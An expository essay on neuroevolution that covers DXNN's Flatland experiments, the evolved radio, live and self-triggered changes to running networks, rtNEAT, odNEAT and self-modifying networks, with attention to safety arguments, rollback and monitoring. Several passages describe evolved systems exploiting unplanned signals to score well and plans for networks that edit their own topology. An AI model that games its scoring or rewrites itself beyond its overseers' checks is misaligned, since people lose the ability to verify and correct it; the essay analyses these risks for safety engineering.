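Sher then scattered black poisonous plants among the green ones. Eating a black plant removes 2,000 energy points, as much as four ordinary plants provide. A range sensor gives the same readings for a green and a black plant of the same size, so no change to the weights or neurons could enable a robot with only range sensors to tell them apart. On average, the populations could tell the plants apart after just over 10,000 evaluations, and in most runs fitness became stable after 40,000.

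Robots that could recognize poison did not always avoid it. Most populations evolved to eat as many plants as possible as fast as possible, and ate some poison along the way. In about a quarter of the runs, the robots avoided poison even when that meant eating less food. Their average fitness was about 60, while the highest fitness in the other runs was about 120. The scoring rule helps explain the difference, because it subtracts nothing for poison. Poison does harm only by draining energy, and a robot that gains 50,000 points of energy from 100 ordinary plants can survive a few losses of 2,000.

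In the last experiment, Sher evolved red predators and blue prey together. The predators gained energy only by catching prey, and the prey ate plants. The runs differed so much that Sher published no graph of average fitness. When the prey evolved to gather food before the predators evolved to hunt, hunting took longer to evolve because the prey were already moving. When the predators evolved to hunt first, many prey died before their way of gathering food could earn a score.

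In most runs, after about 70,000 evaluations, the predators came to push plants along in front of them until a prey robot approached, then attacked. The prey became more cautious and evasive in turn. The fitness score did not explicitly reward ambushes, and the same strategies appeared whether or not the robots had started with color sensors. Sher inferred from recorded simulations that the predators were hiding behind the plants. But prey have to go near plants to eat, so a predator that simply drove towards prey would also push plants in front of it, and Sher reported no test that separates the two explanations.

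The experiments show that a population can acquire a listed sensor and use it. They don't show how much the sensor helped, because no version made the color sensor permanently unavailable. They also provide no evidence about new actuators. In a later talk, *Neuroevolution Through Erlang*, Sher lists only one actuator for these experiments, the two-wheel drive, which every robot needs to move. The operator for adding actuators, which had a 10% chance of selection, therefore apparently had nothing to add.

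### A sensor that nobody listed

Flatland's robots could gain only sensors that Sher had already programmed. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes electronic circuits that came to use a signal nobody had planned for. The circuits were networks of transistors, not neural networks, but they evolved in the usual way, through changes to offspring.

Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor. Layzell supplied no capacitors, only ten transistors on a board with about 1,500 electronic switches. Each genotype set the switches and so determined how the transistors were connected. A computer then took 20 readings of the real circuit's output over two milliseconds and calculated a score:

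fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The second part of the formula was largest when the frequency was steady and on target. It applied only above 60 Hz, so that a circuit couldn't earn points by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. The first part rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell added it to give evolution something to build on, because transistors almost never oscillate by chance.

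Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. Although Layzell had guarded against mains hum, these circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough for two milliseconds to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that the receiver needed. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came close.

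*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, contrasts the evolved radio with an ordinary robot using a distinction from Peter Cariani. He separates systems that can only combine fixed elements in new ways, like forming new words from an existing alphabet, from systems that can add letters to the alphabet. DXNN's sensor operator is of the first kind, since its list of sensors determines in advance what a robot could ever sense, while the evolved radio is of the second.

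Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor, an electrochemical cell made by the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask in the late 1950s. It was a dish of ferrous sulfate solution with small platinum electrodes. Iron threads grew where current flowed between the electrodes. The threads conducted better than the liquid, so they carried more current, while threads that carried none dissolved. Pask rewarded useful responses by supplying more current, which allowed more growth but did not dictate its shape. This growth comes closest to self-triggered mutation because the cell's own currents shaped the threads during operation, although Pask gave the reward.

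The liquid was also sensitive to vibration, temperature, chemicals and magnetic fields, any of which could affect the threads. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe the first test as Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer remembered it. One night in 1956 or 1957, the two men hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic. Pask watched the cell and announced that it was growing an ear. Beer published this account in 2001 and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the cell. The men had supplied the microphone, so the cell perhaps did not gain its sense of hearing entirely by itself.

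Pask's own 1959 report gives better evidence. It describes a cell that first responded to a 50 Hz tone and, with more training, distinguished it from a 100 Hz tone. Training took about half a day. Pask also grew one cell that detected magnetism and another that responded to acidity. Cariani (1998) wrote that these cells were apparently the only artificial devices that had found for themselves which properties of the world were relevant to a task, though in an extremely limited way.

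### What a new device does to a safety argument

A safety argument for a robot usually starts from a description of its inputs and outputs. An engineer might argue that the foraging robot is safe around people because it responds only to smell and can do nothing but roll slowly. Both claims depend on the robot's sensors and actuators staying the same.

A new sensor changes what the robot can react to. Testing two smell sensors at ten levels each takes 100 combinations. A color sensor like Flatland's adds five more readings, which raises the total to ten million combinations at ten levels each, and the old tests cover none of the cases in which color makes a difference. The robot may also start to treat people differently according to the color of their clothes, which it couldn't do before. Cariani explains that such a change can be abrupt because no amount of computation can separate two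 kinds of object if the available measurements don't distinguish them, but one additional measurement can make the separation easy.

A new actuator changes what the robot can do, so the argument about slow wheels does not apply to a gripper, even if the rest of the network stays the same. Combinations of devices can also add abilities. The code in Sher's talk gives later Flatland agents a "speak" actuator and a sound sensor as well as wheels and a spear. An agent with only one of the two sound devices cannot both send and receive sound. In a population with both, one agent's output can change another's behavior, an effect that tests on a single agent would miss.

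DXNN adds devices to offspring, so a program can compare each new genotype's device list with its parent's and hold back any offspring that has gained a device. The engineer then at least knows which part of the safety argument to recheck.

### How far a closed list protects

A designer could argue that the list of devices strongly limits an agent, because DXNN cannot connect a sensor or actuator that isn't on it. Six listed devices allow at most 64 combinations, and a safety argument that covers all of them would remain valid whichever devices an offspring acquired. That argument would also have to cover the many networks that could connect the devices.

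Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, regards this limit as a defect of most artificial evolution, in which organisms can't develop ways of interacting with their surroundings beyond those the designer provided. The limit frustrates researchers who want unbounded evolution, but it helps anyone who has to vouch for the result. In a simulator it is nearly absolute because, as Bird and Layzell point out, a simulation contains only the influences its programmer chose to model. Flatland, for example, has no radio waves, so a robot there can't evolve a radio.

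However, the protection depends on what is on the list. A spear has a fairly narrow range of effects, while a program that can write to a database or alter the network itself has a much wider one. The protection also depends on maintaining the list carefully. The code in Sher's talk defines a fourth actuator for Flatland agents, named "create_offspring", but the line that assembles the final list leaves it out. Adding it to that line would make reproduction available to every later generation.

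An agent can also get new information from its existing devices. Cariani describes two ways to do this. One is to act on an object and observe the result, as a child does by poking it. The other is to put something between the sensor and the world, as people do with a telescope. A robot with wheels and a range sensor could in principle learn which objects are heavy by pushing them, without a weight sensor. *Metasensor* (Braccini, 2024) proposes a layer that searches for the best interpretation of a robot's sensor signals, even while the robot is operating. The meaning of such a robot's sensor signals could therefore change without any change to its list of devices.

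The evolved radio is a harder test. Layzell's board also had a closed list of parts: ten transistors and a set of switches. The list did not include an aerial, and no gene encoded one. The list limited the components but not the physical influences that could reach them.

Bird and Layzell name three conditions for evolving a new sensor such as an aerial: the system must exist in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed function, and those parts must be sensitive to many kinds of influence. A DXNN network in a robot meets the first condition but not the second, because each neuron is a program that does one defined calculation, and the computer's circuits keep small electrical disturbances from changing the result. But even digital hardware gives little protection against such effects if evolution can rewire it. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable digital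 chip to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had none of the timing components an engineer would have used and relied on a subtle analog property of the silicon.

A closed device list is therefore a good safeguard for a software network with well-understood devices, but a poor one for evolved hardware. Real robots fall in between, since a physical sensor may respond to more than the quantity it is meant to measure. A circuit's dependence on an unlisted device can be hard to notice, because the circuit can pass every test run while that device is plugged in. Some of Layzell's circuits used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring and failed when someone unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply.

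## Changing a network while it is running

Offspring mutation happens in a database, so it can safely take a minute or leave the network half connected for part of that time. But a live mutation happens while the network is reading sensors and driving motors. To insert the foraging robot's looped neuron without switching the robot off, an engineer needs a suitable moment for the change, a plan for the signals already moving through the network, starting weights that are safe from the first cycle, and a way to undo the change if the robot starts to misbehave.

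### Timing, memory, starting weights and the way back

Stopping the robot solves the timing problem wherever stopping is safe. A wheeled robot can stand still on a level floor, but a walking robot may fall over, and an aircraft controller that grows in flight can't pause. If the machine keeps moving, the change has to fit between two sense-think-act cycles. If a wheeled robot completes ten cycles a second and the change takes 0.3 seconds, the wheels follow their last command for three cycles. At half a meter per second, the robot rolls 15 centimeters without responding to its sensors.

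The gap between two cycles is also when the fewest signals are in transit. In a network without loops there are none, because the actuators have received their values and the sensors haven't taken new readings. But a loop still holds a value from the last cycle. If the engineer clears it, the robot loses its record of where it last smelled food, while keeping it gives the new network a value that the old one calculated, and the new network may react to it differently. Suppose a later change also links the robot's looped neuron to the left wheel. A stored signal that used to turn the robot left now speeds up both wheels and sends it straight ahead.

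Bad starting weights give an offspring one poor score, but in a live robot they cause an immediate movement, such as a wheel suddenly running backwards. Additions that have no effect at first, such as GNARL's links with a weight of zero, avoid this. But the new part is useless until something raises its weight, which also happens while the robot is moving. The main benefit is that the engineer can raise the weight slowly and watch for trouble.

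An engineer can undo a change by saving a copy of the old network beforehand and swapping it back in. The copy lacks anything the network has learned since, as well as the signals currently circulating in its loops. It also has to take over from wherever the altered network has left the robot. If the robot is stuck in a corner, the old network may never have learned how to get out.

### What DXNN can change in a running network

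DXNN is written in Erlang, which suits this kind of work. Erlang's designers built it for telephone exchanges, which, as Sher points out, have to run for years and undergo maintenance without stopping. In DXNN, every neuron, sensor and actuator is a separate process, a small program that affects the others only by sending them messages. Another process, the cortex, starts each cycle by triggering the sensors. The exoself, which sits outside the network, builds it from the genotype, tunes its weights, and backs them up and restores them.

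With this design, a program could in principle start a new neuron without touching the code or memory of the others. Sher's platform uses it for much less than that:

| Operation | What it acts on | Status in DXNN |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb, back up and restore weights | Running neurons | In routine use between attempts at a task |
| Clear signals and restart loops | Running neurons | In the code, as a full reset |
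| Cancel a mutation that fails partway | Topology in the stored genotype | In use for offspring |
| Add new functions without going offline | Functions available to later offspring | Described by Sher as a feature |
| Add or remove a connection | Running neurons | No command for it in the neuron's running loop |
| Rewrite a network's own code | A running network | Proposed |

Sher's code for a neuron takes fewer than 80 lines. The neuron waits for a message from each of its inputs in a fixed order, calculates its output and sends it on. While it waits, it accepts six commands from the exoself, which tell it to perturb its weights, back them up, restore them, report the backup, reset or stop.

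Each neuron stores incoming values until it has all of them, then multiplies them by its weights. The exoself could therefore change the weights partway through a cycle without losing a signal, although some neurons might switch one cycle before others. In practice the exoself changes the weights between attempts, when this difference in timing doesn't matter.

Changing the connections would be harder. If a program deleted a neuron but left it on another neuron's list of inputs, the second neuron would wait for it forever, and soon the whole network would stop. If a program added a neuron without adding it to the receiving neuron's list of inputs, the new neuron's messages would pile up unread. A neuron with a new loop to itself would freeze, because it would need a previous output before it could produce its first. To insert the robot's looped neuron while the network is running, Sher would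 have to add commands that update the sensor's list of recipients and the wheel neuron's list of inputs in the same cycle, and that give the loop a first value.

The reset command already deals with part of this problem. On the first message, each neuron empties its queue, reports that it is ready and waits. The exoself sends the second message only after every neuron has stopped, and each neuron then sends a fixed starting signal along any backward connections and begins again. If each neuron restarted as soon as it had emptied its own queue, a late signal from a slower neuron could arrive during the new run. This procedure is safe between attempts, but it erases all the network's memory, so a robot in the middle of its search would lose track of the food.

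The backup command either keeps or discards what a neuron learned during a run, a choice that any rollback system for a learning agent has to make. Under the setting Sher calls Darwinian, the neuron backs up its starting weights, and under the Lamarckian setting it backs up the learned ones. An engineer who restores "the previous version" therefore needs to know which setting was used. Under both settings, each backup replaces the one before, so the exoself can go back only one step.

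A program other than the exoself handles structural mutation. *DXNN MK2*, Sher's guide to a later version of the platform, describes a population monitor that starts the agents, waits until their evaluation ends, and then selects, copies and mutates them. The exoself only tunes weights, and a user can turn off even that by limiting it to one attempt.

The population monitor edits genotypes in Mnesia, a database that comes with Erlang. Inserting a neuron requires changes to several records, including those of the neurons on either side. If any of these edits fails, Mnesia cancels them all, so a genotype can't end up half mutated. Running processes don't have this protection. If a program rewired three live neurons and the second one failed to respond, nothing would automatically undo the change to the first.

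Erlang can also load new code while old processes continue to run the previous version. Sher describes adding a new activation function to a population's list without taking the system offline; offspring then begin to pick it up. Sher also suggests that networks might one day rewrite their own source code while running, and that the exoself could recover the system if a rewrite caused a crash. Crashes are easy to detect because Erlang lets one process see that another has died. But a rewritten network could steer the robot into a wall without producing an error. To catch that, the exoself would need to measure bad behavior during the run, since a fitness score for the whole attempt may come too late.

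### Faber TWEANN, DXNN's successor

*Faber TWEANN* (Lefever, 2026) is an Erlang library based on the second version of DXNN. Its overview lists hot code loading, fault tolerance and permanent storage of genotypes in Mnesia as features. In the architecture guide, Lefever argues that adding and removing parts is easy in a network made of processes, while changing a network stored as matrices requires reshaping the matrices, which takes a lot of computation.

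The rest of the documentation describes a method much closer to ordinary offspring mutation. The beginner's guide calls the method offline evolution and explains that the program destroys each running network after evaluating it. To change a structure, the user mutates the genotype and builds a new set of processes from it.

Lefever states in the roadmap that the codebase has never completed a full evolutionary run. The example agents refer to simulated worlds that don't exist, so no fitness score reaches the program that runs evolution, and every agent times out after five seconds with a score of zero. The codebase has settings for DXNN's weight tuning but lacks the modules that would choose which neurons to tune and for how long.

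The library is less able than DXNN to restore an earlier version. Lefever replaced Mnesia with a store in working memory, so the genotypes are lost when the system shuts down. The new store also lacks the multi-step transactions that let Mnesia cancel a half-finished mutation. To save memory, the library keeps only the last 50 entries of each agent's mutation history, which is too few to rebuild a long lineage by replaying it from the first ancestor.

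Some of the design would still be useful for live changes. A neuron stops waiting for an input after ten seconds and shuts down after three such failures in a row, so a missing neighbor can't freeze the network forever. But ten seconds is a long time for a moving robot, and a crash in any process brings down the whole network.

For games and robotics, Lefever provides a separate mode that runs the whole network as one process. Its set_network command replaces the whole network, for example after a mutation, instead of editing the current one. Another program could mutate a copy and send it to the process between two sensor readings. Because the process handles one request at a time, it would never calculate an output with a half-changed network.

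Weights, by contrast, can change in place in this mode. An optional learning process adjusts each one by the rule

Δw = learning rate × input activity × output activity × reward

At the default rate of 0.01, the weight of a connection with an input of 0.8, an output of 0.5 and a reward of 1 rises by 0.004. With a reward of −1, it falls by the same amount. Like DXNN, *Faber TWEANN* lets weights change in a running network, but the topology changes only when a program builds or installs a new one.

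Lefever also reports a bug that anyone planning to swap code in a running system should know about. The library had two versions of its numerical functions, one in Erlang and a faster one in Rust, and silently used the Erlang version when the Rust one was unavailable. For months the two versions disagreed. One function that measured how far apart two sets of weights were returned the sum of the differences in Erlang but their average in Rust. Both sets of tests passed because each checked one version against its own expected results. The library no longer switches silently, and a new test compares the two versions on the same inputs.

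### Replacing soldiers during a game

Replacing a whole controller is much easier than editing one, and two well-known methods that evolve during operation replace whole controllers. *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) introduced rtNEAT, a real-time version of NEAT. It evolves the soldiers in NERO while the player watches and trains them.

Standard NEAT replaces the entire population at the end of each generation. In a game, every soldier's behavior would change at once and then stay the same until the next generation. rtNEAT replaces one soldier at a time. Every n ticks of the game clock, the program goes through the following steps:

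1. It adjusts each soldier's fitness for the size of its species, as in NEAT.
2. It removes the soldier with the lowest result, considering only those that have played for more than a minimum time m.
3. It updates the average fitness of each species and picks one species to reproduce, with a probability proportional to that average.
4. It combines two members of the chosen species into one offspring and puts the offspring into the game.

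In NERO, the removed soldier's body stays on the field and receives the offspring's network. Species still protect new structures, and the program re-sorts the population into species after every five replacements.

The interval between replacements has to suit the minimum time. If the program replaces soldiers too quickly, few of them live long enough for it to judge them, and if it replaces them too slowly, the player gets bored. During any m ticks, the program creates m/n new soldiers, all of which are still too young to remove. In a population of size |P|, the fraction that is too young is therefore

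I = m / (|P| × n)

The designer chooses I, and the program sets the interval:

n = m / (|P| × I)

With 50 soldiers, a minimum time of 500 ticks and half the population too young to replace, the interval between replacements is n = 500 / (50 × 0.5) = 20 ticks. At that rate, a network lasts 1,000 ticks on average. If the designer doubled the minimum time but kept the interval at 20 ticks, all 50 soldiers would be too young and replacement would stall.

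NERO uses the 50% setting, so at any moment half of its soldiers are running networks that the program hasn't had time to evaluate properly. A network that performs badly stays in use until it reaches the minimum age, and rtNEAT has no step for restoring the one it replaced. This is acceptable in a game, and Stanley and colleagues chose video games partly because they carry perhaps the least risk to human life of any real application. If a fleet of delivery robots followed the same rule, half of them would be running inadequately evaluated networks around pedestrians.

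Stanley and colleagues see consistent behavior as an advantage, since the same network chooses an individual's actions for its whole life. This consistency applies to the network, but a body in NERO can start to behave differently within a tick, when a new network takes it over. Anyone who had learned to predict a particular soldier by watching it would have to learn again. Game developers often avoid this problem by training characters beforehand and freezing them before release, but those characters can't adapt to the player.

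### Evolution on board a robot

rtNEAT needs a central program that can see every agent's score. Silva, Urbano and colleagues (2015), in *odNEAT*, removed that requirement for groups of robots. Each robot runs its own evolutionary algorithm on board and shares genotypes with the others.

A robot's virtual energy level rises when the robot performs its task well and falls when it performs badly. If the level drops to a minimum threshold, the robot's program replaces the current controller with a new one bred from its stored genotypes, which include copies received from other robots. The new controller then has a maturation period, during which the program can't replace it. Without this period, a robot might discard a good controller that happened to start in a difficult place.

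The threshold and the maturation period both delay the removal of a bad controller. Suppose the foraging robot started with 100 units of energy, lost one unit per second while it found no food, and had a threshold of 10. A useless controller would then drive it for 90 seconds, or longer if the maturation period exceeded that. An energy score based on food would also stay high for a controller that found plenty of food but bumped into people on the way. A robot that works near people would need a separate safety check that can stop it even during the maturation period.

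Silva and colleagues tested odNEAT on three tasks, in which robots had to gather, navigate around obstacles, or move towards a light. It performed nearly as well as rtNEAT, even though it had no central program, and better than IM-(μ+1), another decentralized method. Researchers later ran odNEAT on real Thymio II robots, which are small wheeled machines, to see whether the robots could learn tasks within an hour.

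odNEAT comes closer to self-triggered change than rtNEAT does, because a robot's own performance triggers each replacement without any outside decision. But it doesn't edit the outgoing controller, and neither the weights nor the topology of a controller change while it is in charge. Both methods thereby avoid the problem of a half-changed network. What they give up is continuity, since the new controller doesn't inherit the contents of the old one's loops or take over a plan that the old one was halfway through.

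### Growing a network during training

*Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for growing a network in place. In deep reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its weights by gradient methods to earn more reward. Liu and colleagues developed the method because such agents gradually become worse at learning. During training, some neurons become dormant, meaning that they output zero for every input in a sample. A dormant neuron receives no useful training signal and tends to stay dormant, so the network gradually loses capacity to learn from new experience.

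Most of the tests use TD3, an algorithm that trains two kinds of network. The actor chooses the agent's actions, and the critic estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. Both start with 25% of their final capacity. The program multiplies the weights of the full-sized network by a mask of zeros and ones, and adds a connection by changing a zero to a one. An engineer therefore knows the largest possible network before training begins, but not which parts will be active at a given time.

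**The growth rule.** At regular intervals, the program takes a sample of the agent's past experience and calculates the gradient for every possible connection, including those that are switched off. In each layer it switches on the k missing connections with the largest gradients, which are the ones where a small change in weight would affect the training error most. The number added falls over time according to

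k = (α/2) × (1 + cos(πt/T_end))

Here t is the current training step, T_end is the step at which growth stops, and α sets the starting number. The program adds about 85% of the starting number a quarter of the way through, 50% halfway through and 15% at three quarters. The new weights are random, but the program limits the disturbance by keeping them within a fixed range. NEAT's insertion rule is instead designed to imitate the connection it replaces.

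After each round of growth, the program prunes neurons that were dormant throughout the sample and makes them available for later growth. The number removed from a layer can't exceed a set fraction, ω, of the number of elements just added there. If too many neurons qualify, the program picks among them at random. Because ω is less than 1, the network keeps growing overall.

This is live mutation because the changes follow a schedule, although the network's activity and gradients determine where each one happens. It is easier than the robot's live mutation because the program can pause the simulator while it edits the network, and because TD3's networks have no loops whose memory needs preserving.

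Liu and colleagues first tried adding connections at random. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, even this beat a fixed network of the same final size, so growth itself provided some of the benefit. Choosing connections by gradient worked better, and pruning improved the results further.

*Neuroplastic Expansion* then compares its full method with four other remedies on five simulated bodies, with seven runs each: resetting part of the network, recycling dormant neurons, normalizing each layer's signals, and adding one large block of new structure a single time. The full method scored highest on four of the five bodies. Adding the single block kept the most neurons active but did well only on Hopper, a comparatively simple one-legged body, so a high proportion of active neurons doesn't guarantee good performance. With a different learning algorithm, the full method also beat all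 four remedies on four tasks in which the agent saw only images.

Another test changed the task during training. The same agent controlled HalfCheetah, then a humanoid, a four-legged "ant" and Hopper, for 1,000 episodes each, and went through the sequence three times. *Neuroplastic Expansion* did much better than ordinary TD3. It roughly matched resetting on most of the bodies and clearly beat it on the humanoid. The method grew only the shared part of the network, not the separate output layer that each body had.

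The most important result for safety appeared late in training. Performance began to vary widely between runs, and in several HalfCheetah runs the agent lost its earlier ability to stand up after a fall. Liu and colleagues suspected that frequent changes to the topology had introduced small errors and caused the agent to forget early skills. The pruning rule may also have contributed, although they didn't test this. A skilled runner seldom falls, so a sample of its experience may contain no falls, and a neuron that matters only for getting up would then look dormant.

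The remedy, called experience review, makes the agent train on old experience. The program measures ε, the rate at which the proportion of active neurons in the critic is changing. At each training step it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is greater than ε, it takes the training sample from the oldest quarter of the stored experience. As growth has less effect on the number of active neurons, ε falls and the agent reviews its early experience more often. This made the agent's performance on the HalfCheetah task more stable late in training. Experience review protects only the skills that appear in the stored experience, and the growth and pruning rules still don't check whether the agent got worse after a change. DXNN's exoself does check this after changing weights, and restores the old weights if the score drops.

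Liu and colleagues also tested growth in the actor and the critic separately. Performance fell sharply when only the actor grew, but much less when only the critic grew. The critic helps train the actor but doesn't control the body, so an engineer could keep the actor's topology fixed and still get much of the benefit. The actor's weights would still change during training.

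## When the network itself triggers the change

DXNN's population monitor, rtNEAT's replacement step and the growth schedule in *Neuroplastic Expansion* all operate outside the network and determine when its structure changes. A designer who wants the foraging robot's network to trigger its own changes has to choose how much control over that timing to give the network, and the options fall into three degrees of self-direction.

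The lowest degree is a fixed growth rule. For example, the robot's software might connect any two neurons that have been active together for ten cycles. The network's activity triggers the rule, but the network has no output that means "add a connection". The middle degree is a learned request, in which one of the network's outputs calls for a change. Training shapes when that output fires, as it does for the outputs that drive the wheels. The robot might learn to add a neuron whenever the smell of food vanishes, because doing so has raised its score. The highest degree is a modeled change, in which the agent predicts how the altered network would behave and compares that with the alternatives before choosing.

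Each degree needs a different check. An engineer can study a growth rule before the robot starts. A learned request needs testing like any other learned behavior, because nobody wrote down when the output should fire. A modeled change is only as good as the agent's predictions and the score it uses to rank the options.

### Random construction within one lifetime

A method can build a network during an agent's life without reaching even the lowest degree. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Constructing Neural Networks Through Random Mutation*, started with input and output neurons and no connections between them. A program then repeated this loop:

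1. It makes random changes to the best network so far, up to 20 at a time in the walking and swimming tasks.
2. It lets the changed network control the body for a fixed interval and scores the result.
3. If the score beats the record, it keeps the new network. Otherwise it returns to the old one.

The program picks one of five equally likely changes: add a connection, remove one, insert a neuron by NEAT's rule, swap a neuron's activation function, or give a connection a new weight from a set of six values. The record shrinks by 0.5% at a time, so a record of 1,000 falls to about 606 after a hundred reductions. Without this shrinking, one lucky score could block every later change. But the shrinking also means the program will sometimes accept a network worse than the one it replaces.

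The network's activity doesn't influence which change comes next or when. It affects the structure only through the score, which determines whether the change stays. Despite the word "self-constructing" in the title, this is live mutation by an outside process.

Schmidgall compared the random method with NEAT and with two methods that train a fixed topology. On a simulated four-legged "ant" it scored highest, with 1,076 against 962 for PPO, a standard gradient method, and 788 for NEAT. Its ant network had 283 connections, while PPO's had 6,336. The win over PPO is weak evidence about speed of learning, because the published settings give PPO one million steps of experience and the random method ten million. The random method came last of the four on a swimming task and third on swinging up a pole.

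In these comparisons, the simulator kept putting the body back at the start. Schmidgall then removed the resets, so an ant that fell over had to get up again. The lengths and weights of its limbs kept changing, limbs stopped working and recovered, and the target direction moved. The sensor readings did not include the changes to the body. After ten million steps, the network had 483 connections, 71% more than before. On the ordinary walking task it scored 856, not far below the 1,076 scored by the network trained with resets.

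Disabling one limb at a time gave a less reassuring result:

| Disabled limb | Average score |
|---|---|
| First front limb | 822 |
| Second front limb | 789 |
| Back left | 658 |
| Back right | 22 |

The network had come to walk almost entirely with the back right limb. Schmidgall attributes this to the program keeping whichever network scored highest while limbs failed at random. A network that relies on one limb scores well whenever that limb works, which is three intervals out of four if all four limbs are equally likely to fail. The acceptance test was therefore selecting partly for luck, and the average scores did not show this.

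### Connections that follow activity and reward

Plantec and colleagues did give the network's own activity control over its wiring. Their method, called Lifelong Neural Developmental Programs, attaches a short list of numbers to every neuron (its state, h) and another to every connection (e). At each time step, small trained networks, the same ones for every neuron and connection, do the following:

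1. Update each neuron's state from its activity, its number of connections and the states of the other neurons.
2. Update each connection's state from the two neurons it joins and the latest reward. The first number in this state is the connection's weight.
3. Calculate a probability of adding each missing connection and of removing each existing one.

The two probabilities for a connection from neuron i to neuron j are

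P(add) = f⁺(hᵢ, hⱼ) and P(remove) = f⁻(eᵢⱼ)

where f⁺ and f⁻ are two of the small trained networks. If f⁺ gives a pair of neurons a probability of 0.02 at every step, the chance that they have become connected within 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Two copies of the same agent can therefore end up with different wiring even if they have the same experiences.

The number of neurons never changes, the input and output neurons stay the same, and no connection can run directly from an input to an output. The rule also stays fixed during an agent's life, and evolution sets its 1,854 parameters between lives, over 10,000 generations. The method thus combines offspring mutation of the rule with self-triggered mutation of the network.

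This makes it an example of a fixed growth rule, though one close to a learned request. Evolution shaped f⁺ and f⁻ to earn reward, much as training would shape an output that requests changes. But the neurons that choose the agent's actions have no such output, and the agent can't change how it responds to a given pattern of activity and reward.

Plantec and colleagues tested the method on four small tasks, with five runs for each setting. For comparison, they ran a version in which the weights could change during life but the connections could not.

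| Task | Connections and weights change | Only weights change |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | Best agents reach the maximum score of 500 | Fails |
| Foraging (find food at either end of a row of five cells) | Higher average fitness | Similar best fitness, lower average |
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | No significant difference in most settings | Better when networks start fully connected |
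| Pendulum (swing up and balance a pendulum) | Solved in a few runs, all starting from empty networks | Not solved |

CartPole is hard for a network that starts out empty or randomly wired. A random controller drops the pole after about 20 steps, which ends the attempt, so a bad network gets little experience to improve from. Plantec and colleagues let each agent try several times without resetting its network. None of the evolved rules produced a working network on the first attempt every time.

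Results improved when the network could organize itself before the task began. For 100 steps, a random process fed artificial signals into the input neurons, and the growth rule responded to them as it would to real ones. Agents prepared this way could often balance the pole on the first attempt, with no reward to guide them. They also kept performing well for more attempts than they had trained on. One agent that had evolved over five attempts, for example, still performed well through ten.

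In the foraging task, the food could switch ends after each find. In the recordings, connections formed towards the output neuron for the end that currently had food, while connections to the other output neuron disappeared. Most agents went to the end where they had last found food and turned back if it was empty. At the default setting the food switched ends half the time, so its last location did not predict its next one. The useful skill was turning back, which requires some record of having just found nothing. A version that stopped changing once the task began, as in the group's earlier *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, did not adapt at all.

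The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of structure, because the version with changing connections also had 26% more parameters for evolution to adjust. The tasks are also tiny, and Plantec and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't yet match standard reinforcement learning.

Two of their observations matter for supervising such a network. First, most of the change tended to happen in a short early period, after which the wiring hardly changed. In some agents, failure at the task was associated with abnormal development during that period. An engineer could therefore concentrate on the early phase and perhaps switch off further growth once it ended. That would probably do little harm in CartPole, but it could remove the ability that foraging depends on. Second, failed runs, mostly on Pendulum, tended to evolve growth rules that produced empty networks, which is possible whenever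 a rule can remove connections.

Xie's SoftModel, from 2026, also grows a network in service, but there a separate language model directs the growth.

### An output that edits the network

*DXNN Platform* and its modular counterpart, both 2010 papers on DXNN, include Sher's idea of an actuator that edits the network, which belongs to the middle degree. This is a small mechanical step, because the output numbers would encode an edit instead of a wheel's speed.

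It is hard to describe an edit in so few numbers. A network of 64 neurons has 4,096 possible connections, so giving each connection its own output would take far more outputs than the network has neurons. Sher (2013), in *Handbook of Neuroevolution Through Erlang*, lists possible actuators that suggest a way around this: "next_node", "modify_node", "swap_node" and "move_node". The names seem to describe a cursor that steps through the network and alters the neuron it has reached, so a few outputs could eventually reach every part. A sensor called "read_self_genotype" would give the network a description of itself. Another would read the genotypes of other agents, and Sher suggests that the simulated world might require the other agent to be willing, or to be subdued or killed first.

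Sher also prepared the platform's numbering for this. The *Handbook* places sensors at −1, the first layer of neurons at 0 and actuators at 1. A new layer takes the midpoint between its neighbors, so a layer added between 0 and 1 is numbered 0.5, and one added between 0 and 0.5 is numbered 0.25. Existing layers keep their numbers. Sher chose the range −1 to 1 because network outputs usually lie within it too. A single output could then point to a layer.

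DXNN's topology-editing actuator remains a plan, with no reported experiment. Sher writes that the system will "eventually" let networks read and modify their own topology, and the list of actuators comes from a thought experiment that assumes unlimited computing power. The book's contents list has no chapter on building or testing such an actuator, and its conclusion reports benchmarks on XOR, pole balancing and a maze. In the mailing-list announcement *DXNN* (G.S., 2012), Sher named self-modification as a research goal but did not include it among the five upcoming features. The agent diagram in Sher's 2013 slides lists "Selfmod. requests" beside the exoself, along with fitness and monitoring signals. In the same slides, Sher describes experiments with self-rewriting networks as easy to do in Erlang but reports none.

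Researchers have tested requests that change weights. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes a network component that learns to alter its own weights. It performed competitively at learning from a few examples and at playing several computer-generated games. The language model with 27 billion parameters that edited its own weights in November 2026 also reached at least the middle degree. Changing weights is easier than changing structure because the network keeps the same shape, so no unit lacks input from a missing neighbor and no new loop needs a starting value.

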